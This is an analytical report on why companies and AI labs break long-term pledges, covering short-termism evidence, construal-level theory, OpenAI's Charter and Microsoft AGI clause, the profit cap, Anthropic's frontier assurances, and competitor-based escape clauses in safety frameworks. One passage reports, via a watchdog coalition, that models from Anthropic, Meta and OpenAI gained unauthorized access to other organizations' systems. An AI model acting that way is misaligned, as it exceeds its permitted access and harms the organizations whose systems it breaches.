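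Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency is too strict because it assumes that each member's influence stays fixed. A group can stick to its plans if it gives impatient members less weight over time. In our example, the impatient director would start with 50 percent of the weight and have about 9 percent after five years. This is mathematically equivalent to continuing to judge every decision by how the directors valued it at the start, which is roughly the effect of a binding pledge. But few companies would reduce a director's voting power for being impatient.

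People can sometimes avoid the conflict by dividing what they own. Millner and Heal imagine twins, one patient and one not, who split an inheritance and spend their halves at their own pace. Shareholders who disagree about when to spend a company's profits can do something similar with dividends. But directors who disagree about a safety test have to make a single decision, because the test can't be divided among them.

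### Evidence that companies sacrifice the long term

Many executives admit they would sacrifice long-term value. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20, and found that 78 percent would give up economic value to keep reported earnings smooth. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, cites two more of their results: about 90 percent of managers felt pressure to meet short-term profit targets, and almost half would rather reject a worthwhile project than miss analysts' profit forecasts. Because these results are self-reported, they don't show how often executives actually make such choices.

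Terry looked for such behavior in data on about 1,500 listed US companies from 1990 to 2018, comparing those that had just met analysts' forecasts with those that had just missed them. Spending on research and development had grown 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met forecasts, and over the next four years their growth in patents was 23 percent lower. Growth in spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ. Under US accounting rules, a company subtracts research spending from profit immediately but spreads the cost of a machine over several years, so cutting research is the quicker way to reach a target. Terry treats the gap in research growth as a sign that some companies cut research to meet forecasts, not as an effect of meeting them.

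Executives' pay gives them a motive to favor the present. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) studied quarters in which a large amount of the chief executive's stock and options was due to vest, meaning the executive could then sell it. Boards had usually set these dates years earlier, so current business conditions were unlikely to explain them. When the vesting amount was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2 percent of the company's assets, or about 11 percent of what an average company invests. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shares soon afterwards.

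These cuts might have been good for the companies if the executives had been investing too much. Edmans and his co-authors looked for other signs of greater efficiency, such as lower operating costs or faster sales growth, and found none. They also got similar results using only stock granted at least two years before, which makes it less likely that boards had timed the vesting to match a lull in opportunities. Still, these tests are indirect. Edmans (2019) later concedes in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is difficult to show that an action erodes long-term value, even if one can show that pay caused the action.

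Stock market pressure seems to matter too. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed US companies with similar private ones, using data on private companies covering more than 400,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. Private companies differ from listed ones in many ways, so this gap could have other causes. More convincingly, the gap disappeared in industries where share prices didn't react to earnings news and was larger where they reacted more.

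Cancer research offers evidence about much longer delays. A company usually has to show that its cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients are expected to survive longer. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one for an early stage of the disease took 18. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) counted trials from 1973 to 2011 and found nearly 12,000 for cancers that had spread widely, just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, and about 500 for prevention.

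The pattern disappeared for cancers where regulators accepted a quicker measure than survival, and it was stronger in privately funded trials than in public ones. This suggests that it wasn't just due to scientists having fewer good ideas for treating early cancers. Budish and his co-authors estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost around 890,000 years of life because of long delays. They can't tell how much of this is due to corporate impatience and how much to patents. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies often file at the time of discovery, so an 18-year trial could use up nearly all of it, and even a very patient company might avoid such a trial.

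Newer studies disagree about the effects of earnings pressure. Companies can raise earnings per share by buying back shares. In SMU's *The Cost of Being Short Term* (2026), Nuri Ersahin and coauthors report that buybacks made to hit earnings targets can reduce productivity for years, as companies cut technology, machines and skilled jobs. A study in INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies’ Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026) links short-term financial pressure to fewer breakthrough innovations. But *Innovation under Pressure* reports that incentives for buybacks aimed at earnings targets led to more valuable and more frequently cited patents, mainly at companies that were already efficient innovators and that reorganized their research without cutting it. The effect of earnings pressure may therefore depend on whether a company responds by cutting waste or useful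 research.

### Why the overall effect may be small

If most companies neglected the future, we would expect their profits to have suffered by now. The economist Steven Kaplan points out that critics have warned about short-termism for decades, while American corporate profits have stayed high. Investors also pay high prices for young companies that lose money, which would make little sense if they cared only about the next quarter.

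Roe (2022) reviewed up to fifty years of American data in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism*. Corporate research spending has grown faster than the economy since the 1970s. Spending on equipment and other physical assets has fallen relative to the economy, but it has fallen faster in Europe and Japan, where stock markets have less influence over companies. Companies have paid out large sums through buybacks and dividends, but they have borrowed similar amounts and still hold near-record cash. Roe concedes that investment might have been higher still without pressure from the stock market.

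Both sides could be right, because the effects Terry estimates are too small to stand out in Roe's trends. In Terry's model of the economy, pressure to meet targets slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 0.25 percent of output over five years. It also raises the value of the average company by about 1 percent. Terry assumes that managers like running large research programs and will overspend on them unless stopped, so owners choose to punish missed targets. The public loses because other companies would have learned from the research that gets cut. In this model, companies cut research because their owners want to discipline managers, and nobody is present-biased.

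Regulators have tended to blame quarterly reporting for companies' focus on the short term. In May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed letting listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The UK stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and the consultancy Stout cites a 2017 study that found no significant rise in investment afterwards. That is a weak test because fewer than 10 percent of companies stopped issuing the reports. A commentary from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, argues that executives' pay cycles put far more pressure on their decisions than reporting frequency does.

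### Incentives that look like present bias

A manager with no present bias may skip the year 5 test because of when she can sell her shares. Suppose investors can't see whether the lab ran the test, and see only that skipping it raised this year's profit by 80. The share price rises, then falls when the lab loses next year's benefit, which is worth 95 today. Shares she sells now gain from the 80, while shares she keeps bear the net loss of 15, so she benefits from skipping the test if she sells more than about 16 percent of her holding. She could have worked this out in year 0, and would have planned then to skip the test. Moving the date on which she can sell would change her decision, whereas a present-biased manager would still want to skip the test.

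A financing deadline can have a similar effect. Suppose the lab has to raise money in year 5, failing would cost it 500, and the delay for testing makes failure 10 percentage points more likely. The test now has an expected cost of 130, which is more than it is worth even to the founder. If she had known about the deadline, she would have asked for an exemption in advance. Once the money arrives, the test's cost returns to its old level, and the lab should be willing to test again.

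Fear of being overtaken is the hardest explanation to distinguish from present bias. If the lab sees a 40 percent chance that a rival will make the benefit worthless within a year, it multiplies the benefit's value of 95 by 0.6 and gets 57, as a lab with a β of 0.6 would. But if that risk is the same every year and the founder knows it, she will use the limit of 57 in her plans too, so the lab will never change its mind. If the risk appears only when a strong rival does, the lab may change its mind because it has learned something new.

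The timing of broken pledges can help distinguish these explanations. Pay, fundraising and rivalry should lead companies to break pledges around share sales, funding rounds and competitors' launches. If present bias is the cause, pledges should be broken whenever a costly test is due, even in years without any of these events.

### What carries over to AI labs

None of these studies measures how AI labs make decisions about safety, so applying them to labs requires inference. Labs spend enormous sums on models and data centers that may take years to pay off, and investors have been willing to fund them, so labs probably don't neglect the future in general. They may still give distant safety benefits too little weight, because those benefits differ from future profits in who receives them and how easily investors can see them.

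Much of the benefit of a safety test goes to people outside the lab. In *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Roe argues that critics often mistake this kind of problem for short-termism. A company may pollute a river because the harm falls on other people, and it could carry on for decades as part of a careful long-term strategy. Making its shareholders more patient wouldn't help the people downstream. If labs resemble the polluter, planning further ahead will protect the public only from harms that would eventually hurt the labs too.

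Investors can count a lab's customers and computing capacity much more easily than the accidents it has avoided. The findings on research cuts and share prices suggest that executives will be most tempted to cut safety work when its cost appears in this year's results but its benefit doesn't. The temptation should grow if a lab goes public and its share price reacts strongly to earnings. The cancer trials suggest, more tentatively, that labs will invest more readily in safety measures that produce measurable results within months than in those whose value may take a decade to appear.

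The evidence on vesting probably applies best to AI labs, since it depends on a common feature of executive pay. Someone judging a lab's pledge can check when its leaders can sell shares and whether those dates fall close to planned releases. Jackson and Yariv's theorem also applies to any lab whose leaders share power and differ in patience, but it is unknown whether they differ enough for it to matter.

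Patience can make a lab more likely to break a safety pledge. Suppose a pledged test costs 20 in lost sales now and lets a rival take business that would have been worth 100 in five years. The test also brings a benefit of 100 after one year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, the lab values the total cost at about 53 and the benefit at 80, so it runs the test. A more patient lab, with a discount factor of 0.95, values the cost at about 97 and the benefit at 95, so it skips the test to protect its distant profits.

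## Judging promises about a distant event such as AGI

The founder in the year-by-year example knew in year 0 what every test would require. People who make promises about a distant event may never have pictured the work involved, and may want to back out once they do. Psychologists have studied this separately from present bias.

### Why distant promises look easier

*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) presents construal-level theory, the proposal that people think of distant events in terms of a few abstract features and of near events in terms of concrete details. For example, someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about celebrating the couple, but the day before the wedding thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory predicts that people choosing for the distant future will care mostly about how good the result would be (desirability),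 while people choosing for the near future will care more about how hard it is to get (feasibility).

In 1998, Liberman and Trope offered students a real choice of academic assignments, some more interesting and some easier. Students choosing for the distant future gave more weight to interest, relative to difficulty, than those choosing for the near future. In another study, students' distant plans depended more on how much they wanted to do something than on how much time they would have.

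This differs from present bias, which shrinks distant costs and benefits alike. If Trope and Liberman are right, a founder looking far ahead will underweight the cost in particular. If she counts only half of it, she will promise any test that costs less than 190, including the year 6 test, which costs 160. The present-biased founder would have wanted to drop that test from the start, whereas this founder wants to drop it once she sees the full cost in year 6. A penalty wouldn't help her, because it would hold her to a test she would not have promised had she counted the full cost. She needed to write down what her staff would have to do before she signed the pledge.

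The evidence that distance makes people think more abstractly has become much weaker. In the first study of the 1998 paper, 32 people read a list of 19 activities and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined doing the activities next year chose more abstract descriptions than those who imagined doing them tomorrow, with a large gap of 0.92 standard deviations. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people in 78 laboratories (*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, 2025) and found a gap of 0.08 standard deviations. On average, the next-year group chose 9.4 abstract descriptions and the tomorrow group chose 9.1. Only five of the 19 activities showed the predicted effect, and another five showed the opposite.

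Distance may not affect moral judgements much either. An earlier study found that people judge virtuous acts more favourably when they are far off, which might explain why pledges are appealing in advance. But *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports no systematic effect of distance in time.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply from defenders of the theory, criticizes the 78-laboratory project for inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. It also reports a new study that did find an effect of distance in time. The complaint about attention has some basis, since about a fifth of the people in the time experiment couldn't correctly say afterwards when they had been asked to imagine the activities happening. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the gap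 stayed at 0.08.

For pledges, whether people neglect difficulty matters more than whether they think abstractly about the future. Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out the question about difficulty. FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their project as the only replication of the 1998 paper. So the finding about assignments still stands, but it is old and nobody seems to have repeated it on a large scale.

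Two other findings are closer to pledging. In *Future Lock-In* (2008), Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman studied choices that people feel they should make but don't want to, such as giving to charity or accepting a policy that would cost them money. In four experiments, people were more willing to make these choices if they would take effect later. Rogers and Bazerman attribute this partly to abstract thinking. That explanation is disputed, but the result doesn't depend on it. However, the result concerns only agreeing to a choice, while a pledge also requires following through.

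Gal Zauberman and John Lynch found in *Resource Slack and Propensity to Discount Delayed Investments of Time Versus Money* (2005) that people expect to have more spare time and money in the future than they have now, and that the difference is usually larger for time. If managers make the same mistake, a lab will be too quick to promise its researchers' time, because next year always looks less busy than this one. A promise to pay for outside testing should be somewhat more likely to be kept than a promise to have the lab's own engineers help with it.

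All of these experiments studied individuals, but a company can assign someone to work out what a promise would require. Readers can usually tell from the text of a pledge whether anyone did this work.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI promised in its Charter to step aside for a safety-conscious rival and help it, because it worried that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for safety precautions. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI, so stepping aside would count as a success. But it said in the same Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge" of AI capabilities to have any influence, which is a reason never to step aside.

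OpenAI also required the rival to be "value-aligned", but didn't define the term. It could mean that the rival's leaders want AGI to benefit everyone, or that its systems reliably do what people intend. "Safety-conscious" is a little easier to judge, because rivals publish some of their policies and test results. Even so, a lab that doesn't want to step aside can usually find an objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. OpenAI could cite those incidents to disqualify either company, although the coalition considers OpenAI's own incident, the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, arguably the most serious.

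The other project must also come "close to building AGI before we do", which has two possible meanings. It may mean that the rival gets close before OpenAI gets close, in which case the promise lapses once OpenAI is close, even if a rival then overtakes it. Or it may mean that the rival gets close before OpenAI has built AGI, in which case OpenAI might have to stop while slightly ahead. The difference hardly mattered in 2018, but it could determine whether the promise applies when labs are months apart.

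OpenAI's sample trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", looks more exact, but whether it is met depends on the forecaster. If the chance is the same each year, it must be just over 29 percent to meet the trigger. A forecaster who puts it at 25 percent gets 44 percent over two years, so OpenAI can carry on, while one who puts it at 35 percent gets 58 percent, so OpenAI has to stop. Both forecasts could be reasonable, and later events wouldn't prove either wrong, since events with a 44 percent chance happen often.

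The forecast also depends on what counts as success. If the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI includes nursing and bricklaying, AGI requires very good robots and may be much further away than if the phrase covers only work done at a computer. Moreover, OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" this one, so it could choose another.

It is unclear what OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it would require. Stopping could mean abandoning its largest training runs or withdrawing ChatGPT from sale. Assisting could mean lending a few researchers or handing over computing capacity and the models themselves. OpenAI left these details to later agreements, which the rival would also have to accept, and named no outside judge for any of the terms.

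| Words in the clause | What someone has to judge | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Value-aligned, safety-conscious" | Whether the rival's aims and precautions are good enough | OpenAI |
| "Comes close" | How near the rival is to AGI, which depends partly on unreleased models | OpenAI, using what the rival discloses |
| "Before we do" | How near OpenAI is | OpenAI, which alone can see all of its own work |
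| "Better-than-even chance" | A two-year forecast, and what counts as AGI | OpenAI, which can also pick a different trigger |
| "Stop competing", "start assisting" | What work ends and what help the rival gets | OpenAI and the rival, by agreement |

The clause fits construal-level theory well because OpenAI described the desirable part, a safe project getting help, and put off the practical part. But it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody in 2018 could have known what an agreement with an unknown rival should contain, though OpenAI could still have said who would decide.

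### What stepping aside would cost

In 2018, OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no products to sell, so keeping a promise about AGI would mainly have meant giving up its researchers' chance to reach AGI first and some of their work.

By 2026, many people had money at stake. According to the investment research firm Sacra, OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a share offering that would value it at more than $1 trillion, and current and former employees have sold about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion. If stepping aside reduced the $852 billion valuation by a tenth, the owners would lose about $85 billion. Not For Private Gain values the stake held by OpenAI's nonprofit parent at close to $200 billion. The nonprofit, which is responsible for protecting the mission, would lose around $20 billion that it could otherwise spend on charity.

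OpenAI's shareholders might lose little if a rival paid generously for the company's help or bought it outright. But OpenAI would have to negotiate either deal while admitting that it was behind.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from the companies' public statements. They treat Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and they are asking for triple damages. OpenAI had no customers who could have complained in 2018, but an agreement in which it actually stopped competing with another lab would now invite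 a similar suit, even if this one fails.

The cost has therefore grown from very little to probably billions, enough to make OpenAI regret the promise even without present bias.

### Whether OpenAI has withdrawn the promise

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) lists five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mentions neither the Charter nor the promise to stop and assist. The closest he comes is saying that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a forecast, and it could come true even if OpenAI never stopped competing with anyone.

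Some readers took the omission as a withdrawal. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a general shift from AGI toward present-day concerns but did not discuss the clause. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work.

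However, OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in mid-August 2026, with the clause intact. When it restructured in 2025, the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the Charter as its principles. A table by the coalition Not For Private Gain lists the promise to stop and assist among the things that survived the restructuring. In September 2026, the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it was still committed to the promise, and to describe how it had prepared to keep it.

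It is therefore wrong to say that OpenAI has repealed its promise to step aside, but it would be rash to rely on that promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. He gave the example of a misplaced worry about releasing GPT-2 in 2019, but did not explain why he left out the promise. If OpenAI has learned something that makes stepping aside a bad idea, it could say so. Until it does, the omission is equally consistent with OpenAI having new information, with it having more to lose by keeping the promise, and with Altman simply writing a shorter document about other things.

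### The clause that Microsoft had money riding on

Another of OpenAI's arrangements that depended on AGI was a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows it through the company's own announcements.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain by announcing AGI early, and Microsoft by delaying the announcement. The Charter gives OpenAI a reason to delay recognizing AGI, because it has to stop competing if it finds that a rival is close.

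The Charter's definition was too loose for a contract worth billions. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft well, because it would keep its rights until OpenAI was capable of paying those investors in full. But the definition had little to do with outperforming humans. A company could earn $100 billion from a very good search engine, and a system that outperformed everyone might earn much less if rivals had one too. The definition also wasn't entirely objective, because deciding whether a system could generate $100 billion still requires a forecast.

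In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained the same.

Two months later, on April 27, the day after Altman's principles appeared, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had replaced the terms. Microsoft would have a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison inferred from those words that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Verge concluded the same.

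With money at stake, the trigger changed from an undefined word to a sum of money, then to a panel's verdict, and finally to a pair of dates. Each change made it easier to tell whether the condition had been met, though the sum and the dates don't measure whether a machine can outperform people. The Charter clause kept its wording throughout, but that doesn't show it was the stronger promise. Nobody stood to lose a specific sum if OpenAI read the clause generously, so nobody insisted on making it more precise.

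This is only one comparison, and the two clauses differ in other ways. Microsoft had to plan its products around the contract every year, while the Charter promise might never apply. A counterparty with money at stake also has a drawback for the public. Microsoft wanted a clear definition to protect its own income, and the two companies could replace AGI with a date in the contract when that suited them both better, without asking anyone else.

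### Could an outsider tell today?

Anyone judging or drafting a distant pledge can ask whether an outsider could tell today if the trigger has been met. It's fine if the trigger hasn't been met, as long as people who want different answers would agree that it hasn't. If they can't agree now, they are unlikely to agree later, when one of them has a lot to lose.

OpenAI's promise to stop and assist fails this test. In April 2026, Desmarais put Anthropic's valuation at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Outsiders could tell from this that OpenAI had a serious rival, but not whether the rival was value-aligned or had a better-than-even chance of building AGI by 2028. They also could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise by carrying on.

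OpenAI's successive terms with Microsoft do better. Outsiders would have needed confidential forecasts to apply the $100 billion definition, though everyone could have agreed that a company far from such profits hadn't met it. They could have checked whether the panel had given a verdict, but the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. Anyone can check whether the 2032 date has arrived. Conditional safety policies can also fail the test, as some thresholds in Anthropic's RSP do.

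OpenAI could have drafted its promise differently. For example, it could have listed 50 occupations and appointed a panel of outside experts to meet every January. If the panel found that a rival's system could do most of the work in 20 of them, and OpenAI's couldn't, OpenAI would have 90 days to halt its largest training run and offer the rival a stated share of its computing capacity. An outsider could read the panel's findings and check whether OpenAI had halted the run. The drafters would also have had to decide what assisting meant while the decision still required little sacrifice.

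A trigger like this has drawbacks. The list of occupations would go out of date, and a rival might train its system to do well on those jobs in particular. The panel would need access to the rival's unreleased models, which OpenAI can't promise. Requiring 20 occupations might also set the trigger too late, after the dangerous part of the race. The drafters could reduce that last risk by choosing a lower number, or by having the panel report each year how far away the trigger seemed.

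Labs are still making proposals about distant events. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far the capabilities of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should exceed those of people. Outsiders could check a pledge to follow such limits only if someone first decided which people and tasks to use for the comparison and who would conduct it. The labs will probably find it easier to settle these details before they know which of them would reach the limit first.

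## Judging promises made before the lab knew its rivals

Early in a race, a lab can promise what it would do as the leader without knowing whether it will ever lead. The promise is easy to make because the lab doubts it will have to keep it, as with any sacrifice that seems unlikely.

### What a promise costs before anyone is ahead

Suppose a new lab gives itself a 10 percent chance of leading the field, a 30 percent chance of surviving as a follower and a 60 percent chance of failing. It considers promising never to release a model more capable than the best one already on sale. If it leads, keeping the promise will cost it 100 in lost sales. If it follows or fails, it will have no such model to hold back, so the promise will cost nothing. The expected cost is therefore 10. If the promise attracts recruits and donations worth 15, the lab gains 5 on average by making it.

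Then the lab turns out to be the leader. The recruits have joined and the donors have paid, so keeping the promise now means a loss of 100 with nothing more to gain. The lab's preferences are the same as before, and the loss is exactly what it forecast. Only its chance of leading has changed, from one in ten to certainty. That news is a poor excuse for breaking the promise, since the promise only required anything of the lab if it led.

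The lab will sign if it thinks its chance of leading is below 15 percent. A more confident lab, with the same values and the same offer from donors, would refuse. A generous promise from a small lab may therefore mainly show that its founders didn't expect to lead.

Founders can also make such a promise in good faith, as a rule for whichever lab ends up leading. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people agree on fair rules more easily when they can't tell how the rules will affect them. Suppose ten labs with equal chances of leading all sign the same promise, and each values another leader's restraint at 20. Each lab expects to gain 18 from the others' restraint and lose 10 from its own, so all ten have a reason to sign even if no donor is watching. The eventual leader will want to break the promise, but the other nine made the same promise in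 return and can fairly insist that it keep its word. If a lab signs alone, its rivals would still like it to hold back, but they gave nothing in return.

A third kind of lab plans from the start to drop the promise if it ever leads. If it expects to lose 30 in reputation by doing so, its average gain from signing is 12 (15 minus a 10 percent chance of losing 30), more than the 5 gained by a lab that means to keep its word. Recruits would learn more from a promise that also requires a sacrifice from a lab that isn't leading, such as giving a tenth of its computing power to safety research every year.

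### OpenAI's cap on investors' profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money while its nonprofit parent stayed in control. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote in *OpenAI LP* (2019) that it expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

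Investments rarely return 100 times the money put in. An investor who saw a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousandfold return gave up only $900,000 in expected profit on that $10 million by accepting the cap. OpenAI was more hopeful and wrote that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. The two sides could agree easily because the investors hardly expected the profits they were giving up.

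OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. In 2023 *The Economist* reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of $1 billion would pass $6 billion after ten years. Few companies' profits grow that fast for decades, so a patient investor might never have reached the cap.

By then OpenAI needed far more money, and investors wanted ordinary shares. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor that led a $40 billion round in 2025, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Investors and staff now hold shares with no limit on their value, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company.

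The change leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does only moderately well. Suppose the old limits added up to $300 billion, and OpenAI eventually pays out $200 billion in profits. Under the cap, investors and staff could have taken all of it, while a 26 percent stake gives the nonprofit $52 billion. If OpenAI instead pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion rather than the $700 billion it would have received under the cap. The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount if the payout is about $405 billion. The nonprofit therefore loses most from the change if OpenAI succeeds on the scale that the cap was meant for. OpenAI also gave it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap.

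In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did in a world with many strong AGI companies. This is an unusually direct statement that a pledge depended on a guess about rivals. His reason is only partly convincing, because labs that compete are unlikely to earn a monopolist's profits, so the cap should matter less to investors than it did in 2019. But rivals also made it harder to raise money under a cap, since investors who disliked it could now take their money to a lab without one.

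Present bias explains little here, because OpenAI removed its profit cap permanently. A present-biased company would have asked for a one-time exception and kept the cap for later funding rounds. Raising money under the cap had become more costly, partly because of rivals. OpenAI had foreseen some of this, writing in 2019 that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years.

### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

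The promise in the worked example resembles one that some people believe Anthropic made. Several of its founders had left OpenAI, and in 2021 they raised $124 million from a small group of backers, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on common benchmarks. Users of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, then discussed Moskovitz's account of an earlier conversation with Amodei. Moskovitz had come away with the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier by launching a model.

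Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a different account on the same forum. He had looked into the company's strategy before joining and never understood it to rule out advancing the state of the art. As he remembered it, Anthropic meant to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities where that helped safety research.

Anthropic's public statements contain evidence for both sides. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also said that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had begun deploying the model once the gap with the best public models was smaller. Moskovitz would have expected this behavior, but Anthropic presented it as a decision about one model. A month later, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising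 document in which Anthropic described plans for a model ten times more capable than the best then available, which gave investors who read it little reason to expect the company to stay behind.

Both men may be accurately describing what they heard. A founder might tell a worried donor that she doesn't intend to push the frontier, and mean it, without considering what she would do with a model that was ahead. The donor could take this as a promise when she remembers only stating an intention. The word "meaningfully" also leaves room for disagreement, because nobody has to settle how large an advance counts until there is one. A backer who wanted to rely on such an assurance should have asked for it in writing, with a named benchmark and a margin.

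Amodei now discusses the conflict openly. In a November 2026 essay, he accepts that his strategy of setting an example works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, agrees that it has sometimes done so but says that at other times it hasn't. Mowshowitz also objects to the strategy itself. By Amodei's own account, a lab can still influence others from second place, so Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gains too little from leading to justify pushing its rivals to go faster.

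### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

A lab that doesn't know what its rivals will do can make its promise conditional on their actions. In September 2023, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models then called ARC Evals, described what a responsible scaling policy should contain. Its description allowed an escape clause that let a lab proceed without its promised protections if it was convinced that reckless rivals would otherwise reach the same capabilities first, as long as it did so openly.

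Labs have since broadened such clauses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, examined the thirteen company safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparing their own risks with those of competitors' models. The three clearest cases had changed over time.

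| Company and date | When it may relax its safeguards | Limits it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe | Acts only in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Calls for US regulation to bring the overall risk down |
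| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Avoids meaningfully raising overall risk, stays more protective than that developer, and announces the change |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organizations don't adopt similar protocols | None stated alongside the clause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | Covers the level of security |

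Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used vaguer terms. Meta, for instance, applied its highest risk category only if a threat would not arise without the model it was assessing. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

The case for these clauses is partly that a lab that holds back alone may prevent very little harm. If a rival already sells a model that can help someone build a weapon, a dangerous customer will use that model instead. The careful lab loses sales, and perhaps the staff and influence that go with them. If it falls far enough behind, the least careful lab will set the standard for everyone. A founder who knows that her lab won't hold back alone is also more honest if she writes that into the pledge. She is then the sophisticated promisor of the year-by-year example, who promises only what her lab will do.

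Williams and her co-authors accept that the reasoning has some appeal, but doubt that a lab could apply it correctly. The lab would first have to establish that the rival's model has passed the threshold, which labs find hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it was still working out whether the model needed them. The lab would then have to judge safeguards that a rival may keep secret. Finally, it would have to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not add much to the total risk. At each step, a lab that wants to relax them has an incentive to overrate its rival's model or underrate its rival's safeguards.

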